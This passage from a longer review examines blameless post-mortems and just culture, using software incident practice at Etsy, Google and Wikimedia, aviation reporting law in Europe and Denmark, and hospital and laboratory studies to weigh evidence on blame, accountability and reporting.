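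Someone usually proposes a fix before the group has finished the timeline. The facilitator asks that person to write the idea down and wait, because early ideas often turn out to be pointless once the group knows the full sequence of events. The timeline can take 35 to 40 minutes of an hour-long meeting. Afterward, a few people who know the systems consider the suggestions for about two working days before deciding which to carry out.

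Etsy and Google disagree about the purpose of the meeting. Google considers a post-mortem without action items ineffective. Allspaw and colleagues write that the goal is to learn how people normally do their work, and that a good meeting may produce no repairs at all. They worry that people who want to "do something" after a painful incident will add another alarm or chart that makes the next incident harder to understand. They judge a meeting by whether at least one person learned something that will change how they work, and whether at least half of those present would come to another. A team could pass both tests and still have the same outage again, which is a serious problem for a company selling a reliable service. It matters less to a research group, whose dead ends usually leave no service to repair, so Etsy's version may be easier for such a group to adopt.

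### Unfinished repairs

*Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) identifies a lack of follow-up as the most common shortcoming in Google's post-mortems, of which the company had written thousands by then. On average, engineers finished urgent action items sooner than minor ones, but among the items still open, those with the second-highest priority had been waiting almost as long as those with the lowest.

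Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, publishes its incident reports, so outsiders can check what happened to the action items in them. Pope and Sillito (2026), in *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution*, traced 1,362 action items from 477 reports written between 2015 and 2024. About 30% had no link to any recorded task or proposed code change. Engineers may have completed some of these without recording a link, but readers can't tell from the report whether they did.

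The action items that did lead to recorded tasks fared better. Of 810 public tasks, engineers had completed 72.6% and abandoned 10.9% by early 2025, and the rest were still open. They had completed only 61.6% of a random sample of other tasks, though much of that gap arose because the other tasks included more duplicates and invalid requests. Closed tasks from incidents had taken longer, with a median of 68 days compared with 29 for the others, and a quarter of the incident tasks had taken more than 447 days. Engineers gave incident tasks higher priority than ordinary work, but they did not generally finish higher-priority tasks faster.

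A task can take a long time without being neglected. Pope and Sillito read the comments on 40 of the tasks and found engineers still investigating the system, trying to reproduce the fault and testing possible remedies. The post-mortem had often identified a problem but not what to change. These figures come from one organization that works unusually openly, so they may not hold for companies that keep their reports private.

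Google's remedies are mostly administrative. Lunney and colleagues recommend starting each action item with a verb, keeping it narrow, and wording it so anyone can tell when it is complete. For example, adding an alert for when more than 1% of responses are errors is a better item than "Investigate monitoring." Google requires at least one high-priority item after any outage visible to users, and directors and vice-presidents regularly review progress. It also encourages owners to close items they will never have time for, so the list contains only work somebody intends to do.

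### Causes that stop too soon

Google's template includes a section for "root causes", and a hurried team can stop at the first one it finds. Lunney and colleagues warn particularly against stopping at a person's mistake. They suggest asking whether a new employee, or a sleepy engineer at 4 a.m., could have made the same mistake, and why the system would have allowed it. They also recommend reading post-mortems of similar incidents, since a team that studies each outage in isolation may fix one instance of a problem and miss the pattern.

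One remark from a senior manager can turn the search for causes back to individuals. The workbook gives the example of a vice-president who says that somebody must have known beforehand that the plan was a bad idea, and asks why nobody listened to that person. It suggests replying by asking whether there were warning signs and why "we" might have dismissed them. This reply still looks for missed warnings, but without singling anyone out. The vice-president's question would also be natural to ask about an abandoned research project.

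Even a thorough post-mortem begins only after something has gone wrong. In *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) open a chapter on safety engineering with a day in 2019 when people using Google Maps mostly couldn't find places in Japan. They consider the resulting post-mortem very good, but treat it as the starting point for a more proactive approach, because a major outage can occur without any single component failing.

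### Reports that nobody reads

A company can also collect lessons that never reach the people who need them. Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues interviewed ten research software engineers at a national space research centre and five engineers at other organizations for *Learning From Software Failures* (2025). The centre had no regular process for learning from failures, and all ten engineers there had met the same kinds of problem more than once. The centre had wiki pages for lessons learned, but most of the engineers barely knew about them and took their problems to one senior colleague instead. That colleague described questionnaires for reviewing failures but admitted that people don't use them, and none of the others mentioned them.

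The study is small, and two of the interviewees were co-authors, though they took no part in the coding or analysis. It offers little evidence on whether blameless post-mortems work, because the centre wasn't holding them. It is useful here because these engineers do research as well as maintain software. They had little time to write things down, and when colleagues left, the centre lost their knowledge. A shared folder of failed approaches could go unread in an alignment group for the same reasons.

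Google's reading clubs and newsletter partly address this. The workbook also recommends writing for people outside the team, with a glossary and enough background to follow the story, and holding reviews where one team explains its incident and others ask questions. Allspaw and colleagues treat the stories as training material, since an engineer who has heard about many kinds of outage is better prepared for an unfamiliar one.

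### Help from language models

Software already does some of the writing. Google's tools copy the timeline, chat logs, incident severity and names of those in charge into a new post-mortem. According to *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), language models can also produce a root-cause report directly from engineers' descriptions of an incident, without first locating the fault and sorting it into a predefined category. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (2026), a work-in-progress paper, applies such models to reports that people have already written, which might make a large archive easier to search.

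A model can assemble a timeline from logs and messages, which could save the team an afternoon of copying, but it can't recover an assumption that nobody wrote down. Etsy found that even a form emailed to the people involved lost the context and dialogue that a meeting provides. If a team accepts a model's draft in place of the meeting, the team may never hear about the expectations and assumptions that Allspaw wanted engineers to feel safe describing.

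## Blame, accountability and the limits of protection in a just culture

Etsy promised not to punish engineers for describing their mistakes. That promise still allowed others to discuss the mistakes and to expect the engineers to do more about them. In ordinary speech, "blame" can mean any of these three things, so people who argue about blameless post-mortems often mean different things by it.

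Near the end of an operation, an anaesthetist reached into a drawer for the drug that reverses paralysis and picked up the drug that causes it. The two vials lay side by side, and both had yellow labels and yellow caps. The patient came to no harm. *Just culture* (Dekker, 2008) reports that the anaesthetist then discussed the mix-up with his colleagues and learned that it had happened to them too. They all knew of the risk, but none had spoken out about it.

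| Response | What it could mean for the anaesthetist | Part of a blameless post-mortem? |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that an act contributed | He gave the paralysing drug a second time | Yes |
| Judging the person at fault | He was careless and should have read the label | No |
| Punishing | The hospital suspends him | No |
| Holding to account | He explains how he came to pick up that vial and helps to change the drawer | Yes |

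A post-mortem still has to state what contributed, including the wrong vial, or it would be useless. It also has to preserve accountability. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher then at Lund University's aviation school, argues that blame reduces accountability because people who expect blame give fewer accounts of what they did. He distinguishes backward-looking accountability, in which the aim is to find someone to punish, from forward-looking accountability, in which the aim is to decide what to change and who will change it. Suspending this anaesthetist would have left his colleagues with the same two vials in their drawers.

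### Why aviation gave up "no-blame"

Aviation safety specialists used to speak of a "no-blame culture". In his foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the Global Aviation Information Network of airlines, unions and regulators, the psychologist James Reason explained why they stopped. He thought "no-blame" was a clear improvement on the punitive cultures before it, since many unsafe acts are slips that even the best people make, and punishment does little to prevent them. But it didn't deal with people who wilfully and often repeatedly did dangerous things, and it offered no way to tell culpable acts from the rest. EUROCONTROL's *Establishment of ‘Just Culture’ Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* (2006), guidance from Europe's air traffic organization, adds that employees themselves would not find a blanket amnesty credible.

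Reason proposed a just culture instead, an atmosphere of trust in which people are willing to report safety problems and know which behaviour is unacceptable. He wrote that organizations trying this judged only around 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. He called this figure a general indication and cited no study for it, and it must depend on who did the judging. If the figure is roughly right, people can report the large majority of unsafe acts without fear.

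The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* wrote just culture into law. It defines a just culture as one that does not punish people for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training" but does not tolerate "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts". Employers may not use a report against the person who made it or anyone it mentions. This protection is broader than the American waiver, which protects only the person who files the report and does not bind airlines.

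The European protection does not cover wilful misconduct. It also does not cover severe disregard of an obvious risk if the person failed profoundly in their professional duty and caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. National criminal law can override parts of the protection, and injured people can still sue.

GAIN takes its distinction between negligence and recklessness from David Marx, who wrote a guide to just culture for hospital executives. A negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed, while a reckless person sees the risk and takes it anyway without justification. GAIN recommends that employers punish recklessness but not ordinary negligence. It rejects the common alternative of punishing people according to the damage they did, because people can control what they intend but not when they will slip.

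### The substitution test

To decide individual cases, GAIN reproduces a decision tree that Reason published in 1997. Investigators apply it separately to each unsafe act, asking these questions in order:

1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences?
2. Had the person taken alcohol or drugs, and if so, was there a medical reason?
3. Did the person knowingly break safety rules, and were those rules workable?
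4. Could someone equally motivated, competent and qualified have made the same error in similar circumstances?
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts?

Question 4 is the substitution test, which the person's peers answer. If they say yes, the person is probably blameless. If they say no, the investigators look for gaps in training, selection or experience before they consider negligence.

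The anaesthetist passes the test easily, since his colleagues had made the same mistake. Dekker also describes a surgeon who is much harder to place. After he moved from Britain to New Zealand, three of his patients died during or soon after surgery, and he faced manslaughter charges. A professional college had found that he managed seven cases incompetently, which suggests that a comparable surgeon would have done better. He therefore probably fails the test, and the investigators turn to his circumstances. The hospital lacked procedures for quality control, and he testified that he had no regular junior staff and had to operate with medical students. The tree directs the peers to these conditions, but it can end in "negligent" or "system-induced" depending on how much weight they give them.

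The answer can also depend on how the question is worded. Reason asked whether a colleague *could* have made the same error. In GAIN's worked example, the investigator asks a colleague whether they *would* have acted differently. The crew of TWA Flight 514 pass Reason's version, because a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier. Under GAIN's version, the result depends on which colleague the investigator asks, because another pilot that day avoided the problem by requesting an altitude limit.

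A bad habit shared by a whole profession will always pass a test that asks whether peers would have done the same, because each of the anaesthetists could point to the others. That is a good reason not to punish any of them, but the hospital still needs to move the vials.

### Second stories and hindsight

Peers can only put themselves in someone's position if they know what that position was, so they need the "second story" of the failure. In his essay on Kitchen Soap, Allspaw takes this term, and its contrast with a "first story", from the book *Behind Human Error*. In a first story, human error is the cause of the failure and the remedy is to tell people to be more careful, while in a second story the error is an effect of weaknesses deeper in the organization.

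Second stories are based on the assumption that people act sensibly given what they know and want at the time, which is called local rationality. Allspaw quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who says that accidents happen because people believe that the accident can't happen, that it has no connection with what they are doing, or that the result they want is worth the risk. The crew of Flight 514 thought it couldn't happen because they assumed that a controller would not clear them into a mountain.

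Hollnagel's list also fits people whom a just culture would punish. A pilot who flies drunk to stay on schedule may well believe that arriving on time is worth the risk. Local rationality is therefore a good way to find out why someone acted, but it cannot show that the act was excusable.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterwards that an event was predictable at the time, makes second stories harder to reconstruct. An investigator knows which signals turned out to matter, but the person on duty saw many signals and didn't know which would. In EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), Steven Shorrock, who edits the organization's safety magazine, lists ten biases that distort judgments of other people's work. They include hindsight bias and outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result. Paraphrasing Hollnagel, he adds that the standard for judging work often changes,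 because managers want people to be quick while things go well but ask after a failure why they weren't thorough.

According to the preamble of the European regulation, governments should not prosecute officials who analyse reports over decisions that were proportionate given the information available at the time. An official may read a report in March, decide that it needs no action, and look negligent in hindsight after a crash in June. Any post-mortem can use the same standard. The group lists what the person knew at the time and compares the decision with only that list.

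### Who draws the line

Even after a careful second story, somebody still has to decide whether the person was reckless. Dekker mainly objects that the guidance on just culture treats this as a matter of drawing a clear line between culpable and blameless acts. In his view, no act is culpable in itself. GAIN's definition of negligence relies on phrases such as "reasonable care", which someone has to interpret after the event. Shorrock similarly complains that the European regulation does not define "gross negligence". Dekker concludes that who draws the line matters more than where they draw it.

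There is some evidence that people disagree about how harsh discipline should be. Woodlock's *Procedural justice for all* describes a survey by Cromie and Bott of staff at six sites of an aircraft maintenance company in Europe and North America. The North American sites proposed harsher discipline than the European ones. Engineers and managers were more lenient than operational staff, and experienced staff were more lenient than junior staff. Courts have also disagreed about individual blame. A Greek court convicted a maintenance engineer of manslaughter over the 2005 crash of Helios flight 522, but he was cleared on appeal after an eight-year legal fight.

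Each possible judge has weaknesses. Some countries place an aviation prosecutor inside the regulator, where the prosecutor will understand the work. But the regulator may have contributed to the incident through poor oversight, and would benefit if a pilot took the blame. A profession's own disciplinary board may sacrifice a member to keep outsiders from interfering. Dekker advises organizations to decide who will judge, involve the practitioner's peers, and have a separate safety department handle the incident so that the process doesn't look like a performance review. Allspaw likewise says that managers can't draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior without the engineers who do the work.

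Dekker's philosophical claim goes further than this advice requires. A judgment can depend on who makes it and still rest on better or worse evidence, and Dekker accepts that people can make such judgments. Reason also thought that an organization should negotiate the line first and settle the grey areas case by case. They disagree about what culpability is, but a group could follow both men's advice fairly easily.

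Fair procedure seems to matter to the people being judged. Woodlock surveyed licensed aircraft maintenance engineers in Norway, Sweden and Portugal, and found that their support for the rules correlated more strongly with feeling fairly treated than with fearing legal consequences. But engineers who already supported the rules may have been more likely to call their treatment fair.

European law requires aviation organizations to consult staff representatives and then adopt internal rules on just culture. Written rules offer some protection against a change of manager, which Shorrock says can undo years of trust, but they still have to be enforced. In its evaluation of the regulation, the European Commission reports difficulties in implementing the just-culture provisions, and Woodlock notes shortcomings in how some countries had designated the body meant to oversee them.

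### Blame that people keep to themselves

J. Paul Reed, who writes about software operations, objects to the word "blameless". He argues that because people cannot stop blaming, a group should aim to be "blame-aware".

Experience in aviation supports him. A promise from management not to punish anyone doesn't stop colleagues from judging each other. Shorrock writes that professionals tend to fear their peers' judgment most. In the same issue of EUROCONTROL's magazine, Martina Ivaldi and two colleagues describe operators who hesitate to report because other operators tease or judge them, even where the company has built a fair reporting system.

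Allspaw had conceded much of this in 2012, when he wrote that hindsight bias would continue to cloud Etsy's assessments. He also accepted that people find it hard to escape the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining others' actions by their character and overlooking their situation. Reed and Allspaw may therefore differ little in practice, but Reed's term has an advantage. If a team believes it is already blameless, a member who privately thinks the outage was a colleague's fault has no acceptable way to say so, and nobody can correct the thought. A facilitator who expects blame can let the member voice it and then ask what the colleague knew at the time.

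An organization has much more control over punishment than over blame. It can promise not to dismiss, demote or fine people for an honest error, and everyone can see whether it keeps that promise, but it can't guarantee that nobody will think less of them.

### Reports that protect managers

Blameless language can also hide a manager's decision. If a director cancels load tests to save money and the service then collapses, the post-mortem may record only "gaps in the testing process". Shorrock points out that such decisions leave little evidence anyway, because offices, unlike flight decks, have no recorders.

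Blame would not necessarily reach managers any better. Lea-Sophie Vink of Austro Control, Austria's air traffic service, examined hundreds of cases in which organizations had handled just culture badly after major accidents. She repeatedly found that people had made unintended errors after their tools and procedures failed them, and that the press or the courts blamed them while the organization usually escaped blame. She selected cases that had gone badly, so they can't show how often this happens.

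Her main example is the Air New Zealand aircraft that hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, killing all 257 people on board. In the first official account, the chief inspector of air accidents blamed the pilots but missed the airline's role. A Royal Commission then blamed the state-owned airline and accused its witnesses of lying. On appeal, the Privy Council in London upheld the finding that the crew had been misdirected about their flight path, but found no evidence of a conspiracy. The government apologized in 2019.

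A better remedy for vagueness is to record each decision with the decision-maker's role, the date and the reasons. For example, "The director cancelled the load tests on 3 May because the budget had run out" identifies who did what without judging them. GAIN also reprints a chart by the psychologist Patrick Hudson with separate questions for managers and supervisors about each kind of rule-breaking. If workers broke a rule because they couldn't follow it and still get the job done, managers using the chart ask how the poor procedure got approved. Hudson blames everyone in this case, because the workers should have reported the problem and their supervisors and managers should have listened.

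### A repeated honest error

Suppose an engineer deletes the wrong database three times in a year, each time by choosing the wrong name from a list. People who distrust blameless practice expect a company to ignore such a record.

GAIN's guidance is to look first for the cause of the repeated slip. Some tasks produce errors no matter who does them, so the company should find out whether other engineers make the same slip about as often. If they do, it should redesign the list. If only this engineer does, the cause may be a recent trauma or some other distraction, and GAIN suggests helping with the task or moving the person off it for a time. In Reason's tree, too, a history of unsafe acts indicates a need for training or counselling and does not by itself make the person culpable.

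The engineer may still experience all of this as punishment. Allspaw put retraining in the same category as shaming, and Dekker warns against retraining that is really punitive. European law permits action needed for safety but forbids employers from harming people on the basis of their reports. Moving someone to other work could be both necessary for safety and harmful to them. A company can reduce the conflict by leaving pay and rank alone and by letting the engineer help choose the remedy. It can't remove the conflict, because it learned about the pattern from reports it had promised not to use against anyone.

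A post-mortem won't reveal poor work that never causes an incident. The company has to deal with that work through ordinary management, as NHS England and Google do.

### An ignored warning

Joji Waites and James Burnell of the British Airline Pilots' Association, also writing in EUROCONTROL's magazine, describe a large company that introduced a new ground procedure. Several pilots reported that it put them under pressure while they prepared for the next flight. An investigator treated one captain's report as a one-off error in the process. The pilots stopped reporting the problem and worked around it. This is the pilots' account, and the article does not include the company's reply.

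If an accident had followed, people would have asked who ignored the warnings. An investigator who saw only one report might reasonably have thought it was an isolated event. Someone who read all the reports and missed the pattern was negligent at most, and GAIN's policy would protect that person. Someone who saw the pattern, understood the danger and set the reports aside because a change would cost money comes much closer to recklessness. A post-mortem can distinguish these cases only if it records who received each warning, when they received it, and what else they knew.

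If a post-mortem covers an ignored warning, it should also record how many other warnings arrived in the same period. After a failure, investigators can usually find someone who predicted it, but few people count the equally confident warnings that were not followed by a failure. Without that count, the ignored warning looks more obviously correct than it did at the time.

### A leader's bad order

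Dekker considers it unfair to hold people accountable for a result when they had too little authority to choose the course of action. For example, the director of a small company might order an engineer to launch a product without the usual test. If the engineer objects but obeys, and the launch destroys customers' data, the engineer would probably pass the substitution test, since most colleagues in that position would also have obeyed.

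The director's order needs a separate assessment. Dekker notes that managers may have faced similar conflicts, and an investor might have threatened to withdraw if the launch slipped. If the director honestly misjudged the risk, a just culture protects the director too, though the director still has to explain the order and help repair the damage. If the engineer had shown that the data would probably be lost and the director went ahead anyway, that protection may no longer apply.

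In a company or research group of this size, the director would normally decide who had been reckless. The director would then have the same conflict of interest as a regulator that prosecutes a pilot after its own poor oversight, so a board member or somebody outside the organization should decide instead.

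## Whether removing punishment produces more reports and more learning

Organizations that stop punishing people for admitting errors usually expect more reports and, by learning from them, fewer failures. There is fairly good evidence that people report more, although nearly every organization that removed punishment changed other things at the same time. The evidence that failures decrease is much weaker. Studies of team debriefs show that people do better after reviewing their work, but those studies compared holding a review with not holding one, so they don't show whether a promise not to punish makes any difference.

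### Denmark before and after its 2001 law

In the 1990s, Danish pilots who reported safety problems to the civil aviation authority had no legal protection. Journalists could request the reports, and prosecutors could act on them. In 1997, the freedom of information act forced the authority to disclose some of the reports' contents. Operators complained, and the authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a set of slides by the authority's director of quality and analysis (Christensen, 2007).

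The slides give no counts for either year. Still, the fall suggests that losing confidentiality can discourage reporting even when penalties stay the same. Publicity may have worried people as much as prosecution did, since Christensen doesn't mention anyone losing a licence or a job over a released report.

In 2000, the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association went on prime-time television to describe the obstacles to safety reporting. Parliament then voted unanimously to change the law, and a new reporting system began in August 2001. The online aviation reference SKYbrary describes its terms in *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). People who report an event within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined for it, unless it was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The system also promises confidentiality, and breaking that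 promise is an offence. Employers may still retrain controllers or take them off duty to keep flights safe, but not as a punishment.

Two years later, Denmark told the International Civil Aviation Organization in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) that reports about flight operations had risen by more than 75%. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, about 69% of them on flight operations and 24% on air traffic control. The increase lasted. By March 2007, according to Christensen, the system had collected 20,722 reports, an average of about 3,700 a year.

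But the same law made reporting compulsory, with possible fines for failing to report an incident. The Danish paper compares the new system with the earlier "non-mandatory reporting", so these figures can't show how much of the rise came from the protection and how much from the duty to report. The protection and the duty also reinforced each other. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only after reporting it too, so anyone whose error had a witness has a strong reason to file.

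The threat of a fine probably doesn't explain the whole rise. It works only if the authority can learn about an error in some other way, and a pilot alone in a small aircraft can often keep a mistake secret. This argument is plausible but untested, because Denmark never required reports without also protecting the people who made them.

The most dramatic Danish figures come from Peter Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider. GAIN's guide to just culture lists 980 reports in the first year of the new system, compared with 15 the year before. Most of this 65-fold increase may come from a wider definition of what to report. Reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Since 15 was also the previous year's total, the older reports seem to have covered nothing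 else. The new rules also covered events such as equipment failures and departures from procedure.

On a like-for-like comparison, then, reporting still roughly tripled, and the rise was in the kind of event that controllers had been hiding because they feared sanctions. Naviair had also briefed its controllers extensively, let them report by computer, and set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists who told people what had happened to their reports. Christensen lists several things that determine whether someone reports, including knowing the system, finding it easy to use, seeing some value in it and fearing the consequences, and Denmark changed nearly all of them at once.

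### A workforce that confessed too readily

Fear of punishment doesn't always keep people silent. Dekker and Tom Laursen, an air traffic controller who had also run incident investigations, followed an anonymous organization for two years and published the results as *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007) in the magazine Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare. The organization employed 1,400 people, including 400 operators who worked directly with a process where errors could be dangerous.

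For about the first six months, an operator involved in an incident had to report it to a line manager, who usually responded with a reminder, coaching or retraining. Operators had little choice, because colleagues would otherwise notice the incident and report it, which could have harsher consequences. The organization then let operators bypass their managers and report to a safety staff of fellow operators, and nobody outside that staff could connect a person with an incident.

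Dekker and Laursen interviewed operators before and after the change and read the organization's internal reports. They found that people had been very ready to confess under the old system, almost as a point of honour. A quick admission satisfied the manager, who then had no need to look deeper. It also spared the operator further questions and could keep the case from reaching the regulator. One operator said of an incident, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place". The manager had already assumed a single cause, which helped the operator maintain a version kinder to the front-line staff.

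The organization learned very little from these confessions. According to one internal memo, a manager had reminded an operator to set priorities and follow the rules. According to another, a trainee no longer worked there. Incidents often happened again to a different operator, and their total number did not go down.

After the change, operators sent in more reports, with more relevant detail. Investigators listed more contributing factors and stopped using phrases such as "the operator should have". The person involved could comment on the report before the investigators published it. One operator said the interviewer, a colleague, had asked about things the operator had never noticed.

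The interviews suggested that operators had become more willing to report mainly because they realized they could "make a difference", and less because they no longer feared retribution. This finding is open to doubt because the organization had changed who received the reports, who asked the questions and what happened afterwards, and the operators may not have known which change affected them most. People may also prefer to say they wanted to help than to admit they had been afraid.

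Dekker and Laursen were closely involved in developing the safety staff, so they were partly judging their own work. They give no figures for the increase in reports and don't say whether incidents became rarer. They regard the deeper investigations as a precondition for learning, which is a more modest claim than saying the organization became safer.

The study's most useful finding is that people owned up to their errors under the old system, so anyone who only counted reports might have thought it was working. A research group could have the same problem if its members readily admitted that a project failed because they "ran out of time", but nobody asked what they had been trying to do with that time.

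Other research suggests that people need a reason to report as well as protection from punishment. *Assessment of nurse’s perceived just culture*, a study of hospital nurses, cites earlier findings that health workers withhold reports because they fear blame and because they don't believe a report will lead to improvement.

### Hospital units with more recorded errors

An immediate manager's behaviour may matter as much as the formal rules. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied eight units in two US teaching hospitals and found that the better-led ones had more drug errors on record, though she had expected them to make fewer.

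Trained investigators, working separately from Edmondson, had looked for drug errors in each unit over six months. They read patients' charts, visited the units daily and collected confidential written reports. The rates they found ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Edmondson surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. She ranked the units by error rate and by how highly staff rated the nurse manager's coaching. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.74, where 1 would mean they matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated.

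Edmondson's explanation is that staff in the better-led units were more willing to let others see their errors. She could partly test this because the investigators had recorded how they found each error. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports and 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts. With eight units, the second correlation could easily be chance. If the better-led units had been more careless, it should have been higher.

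A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial". In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse from one of the more open units says she trusts her colleagues not to make her feel worse than she already does.

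The study covered only eight units. The survey question closest to punishment asked staff whether a mistake would be held against them, and the correlation between more lenient answers and higher error rates was 0.44, too weak to rule out chance. Edmondson also acknowledges that she couldn't separate errors made from errors detected, so the open units may have made fewer errors than the others, more, or about the same number.

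### Just-culture programmes in hospitals

Since 2004, US hospitals have been able to ask their staff how the hospital responds to error, using a survey from the government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). *Just culture: It's more than policy* (2019), an article in Nursing Management, reports that non-punitive response to error has been a weak point in every edition of the survey. In AHRQ's 2018 results from 630 hospitals, 47% of answers on this subject were positive, the lowest share for any subject in the survey.

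Many of those hospitals had already adopted a just culture. Edwards (2018), in *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals*, combined a questionnaire answered by 270 hospitals with the AHRQ survey and public quality ratings. Physician's Weekly (2018) puts the number of adopters at 211. Edwards found no improvement in how staff rated their hospital's response to error, and no link between just culture and the quality ratings.

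The people who answered for the hospitals were more positive than the nurses and doctors. More than half thought just culture had helped, and 27% saw no apparent effect, according to HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals*. They may have been more positive because people who introduce a policy rarely fear it themselves.

Edwards's result is good reason not to expect much from a written policy, but it is weaker evidence against blameless practice itself. Hospitals reported their own adoption, so one that had only circulated a document could count the same as one that had retrained every manager. Only 59 hospitals had not adopted a just culture, so the comparison group was small, and hospitals with a blame problem may have been more likely to adopt one. The 33 hospitals that rated the effect as strongly positive also had somewhat better procedures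 for reviewing clinical work, but a well-run hospital might do well at both for other reasons.

AHRQ's 2016 webcast, *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture Results*, described initiatives that AHRQ said had improved hospital staff's ratings, particularly of non-punitive response. AHRQ chose these examples because they had worked, so they show that improvement is possible but not how common it is.

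*From blame to learning* (Badran, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cairo, reports much larger effects. The researchers gave the head nurses of an 800-bed hospital eight sessions on just culture over a month, including role play in giving feedback without blame. Before and after the course, 400 staff nurses filled in questionnaires. Their average score for staying silent about problems fell from 31.8 to 19.7 on a scale from 9 to 45, and they said they reported errors more often and more accurately.

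The study had no comparison group, and the hospital was already working towards new accreditation requirements on patient safety. The nurses' answers are also a poor substitute for a count of actual reports, since nurses whose managers had just taken a course on openness could guess which answers the managers wanted. In addition, one table sorts the head nurses by how much they knew about just culture, but its groups add up to 50 people, although the study had 70. The course may well have helped, but the size of the effect is hard to believe without a count of reports and data from a second hospital.

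Researchers have rarely run that kind of test. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies, published from January 2021 to July 2026, of how organizations treat health workers after an incident. Forty of the studies measured the workers' distress or recovery, and supportive, non-punitive treatment was generally associated with less distress. None followed workers over time to see whether they reported more incidents or spoke up more. The review focused on people who had been through an incident, so it might not include training studies such as the one in Cairo.

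These findings give employers a good reason to treat people kindly after an error, but they don't establish that kind treatment leads to more reports. Most of the studies questioned people only once, so workers' distress could also have affected how they described their employers.

### Laboratories

There is a little evidence from researchers. For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Vijayan (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked with infectious agents. Twelve said that their organization had a reporting system but that people used it only for serious incidents. The reasons they gave included blame, stigma, complicated paperwork, fear of losing their jobs and a zero-incident policy.

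One participant described a colleague who took HIV samples out of a freezing tank without wearing goggles. The vials burst, and some drops got into the colleague's eyes. The colleague urgently needed medical treatment but hesitated to tell the supervisor for fear of a scolding, and reported the accident only after a lot of persuasion. Another participant complained that the safety department responded to reports by emailing new rules without asking why the incidents had happened.

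A supervisor who encouraged reporting said the team needed two or three years to stop seeing reports as negative. Even then, people mostly did not report minor incidents. If that experience is typical, a study that ends three months after a training course may be too short to show much.

Vijayan recruited participants from her own network, so the proportion who kept quiet may be different elsewhere. The incidents were also all accidents with equipment and samples. A researcher who hides a burst vial might still talk freely about a failed hypothesis, which is more respectable in science.

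### Why a count of reports doesn't measure safety

NASA's warning that its reports don't show how often things go wrong applies to any reporting system, because the count depends on three things at once:

reports = errors × share noticed × share of noticed errors that people report

Suppose engineers notice 200 errors in a year and file reports on 20 of them, or 10%. The company then introduces blameless reviews. The next year, engineers notice 100 errors and file reports on 60 of them, or 60%. A manager who looks only at the reports will think errors have tripled, even though the number engineers noticed has halved.

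For this reason, GAIN advises against treating an increase in reports as a sign of danger or an absence of reports as a sign of safety. It even calls any increase a healthy sign, which is too optimistic, because reports also rise when people make more errors.

Danish figures on runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be, illustrate the difficulty. Reports had revealed many near misses of this kind, and the authority began a campaign against them in autumn 2002. Christensen gives these numbers for private aviation:

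| Year | Runway incursions |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 23 |
| 2003 | 52 |
| 2004 | 31 |
| 2005 | 18 |
| 2006 | 9 |

The 2003 rise could mean that more pilots strayed onto runways, but it seems more likely that the campaign taught them to recognize and report incursions. The later fall is more encouraging, because reports of all kinds still averaged more over the whole period than in 2002, so there is no sign that pilots had generally lost interest in reporting. The authority had also traced most of the problem to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, which gave it something specific to work on.

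This is the strongest evidence in the Danish record that reports led to safer flying, but it covers only one hazard, mainly at one airport. The number of training flights there may also have changed.

The count becomes even less informative once managers reward or punish people according to it. Staff can achieve a target of zero incidents by keeping quiet, as some of Vijayan's participants did. GAIN warns of the opposite mistake, asking each department for a monthly quota of reports, which staff could meet with trivial ones.

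Counting only serious accidents avoids some of these problems, since a crash is hard to conceal. But Dekker and Laursen point out that accidents in very safe industries are too rare for a change in their number to prove anything. They also cite a review of 58 studies of safety interventions that could hardly demonstrate any effects on organizational learning, because those effects were so mixed up with other influences. A more reliable measure would require someone to look for errors independently, as the investigators in Edmondson's hospitals did by reading the charts every day, and few organizations want to pay for that.

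### Team debriefs and performance

Experiments avoid part of the difficulty because researchers can give people a task and measure how well they do it. Many experiments have tested debriefs, in which people discuss a recent task and what to do differently next time. The US Army's after-action reviews are one form of debrief.

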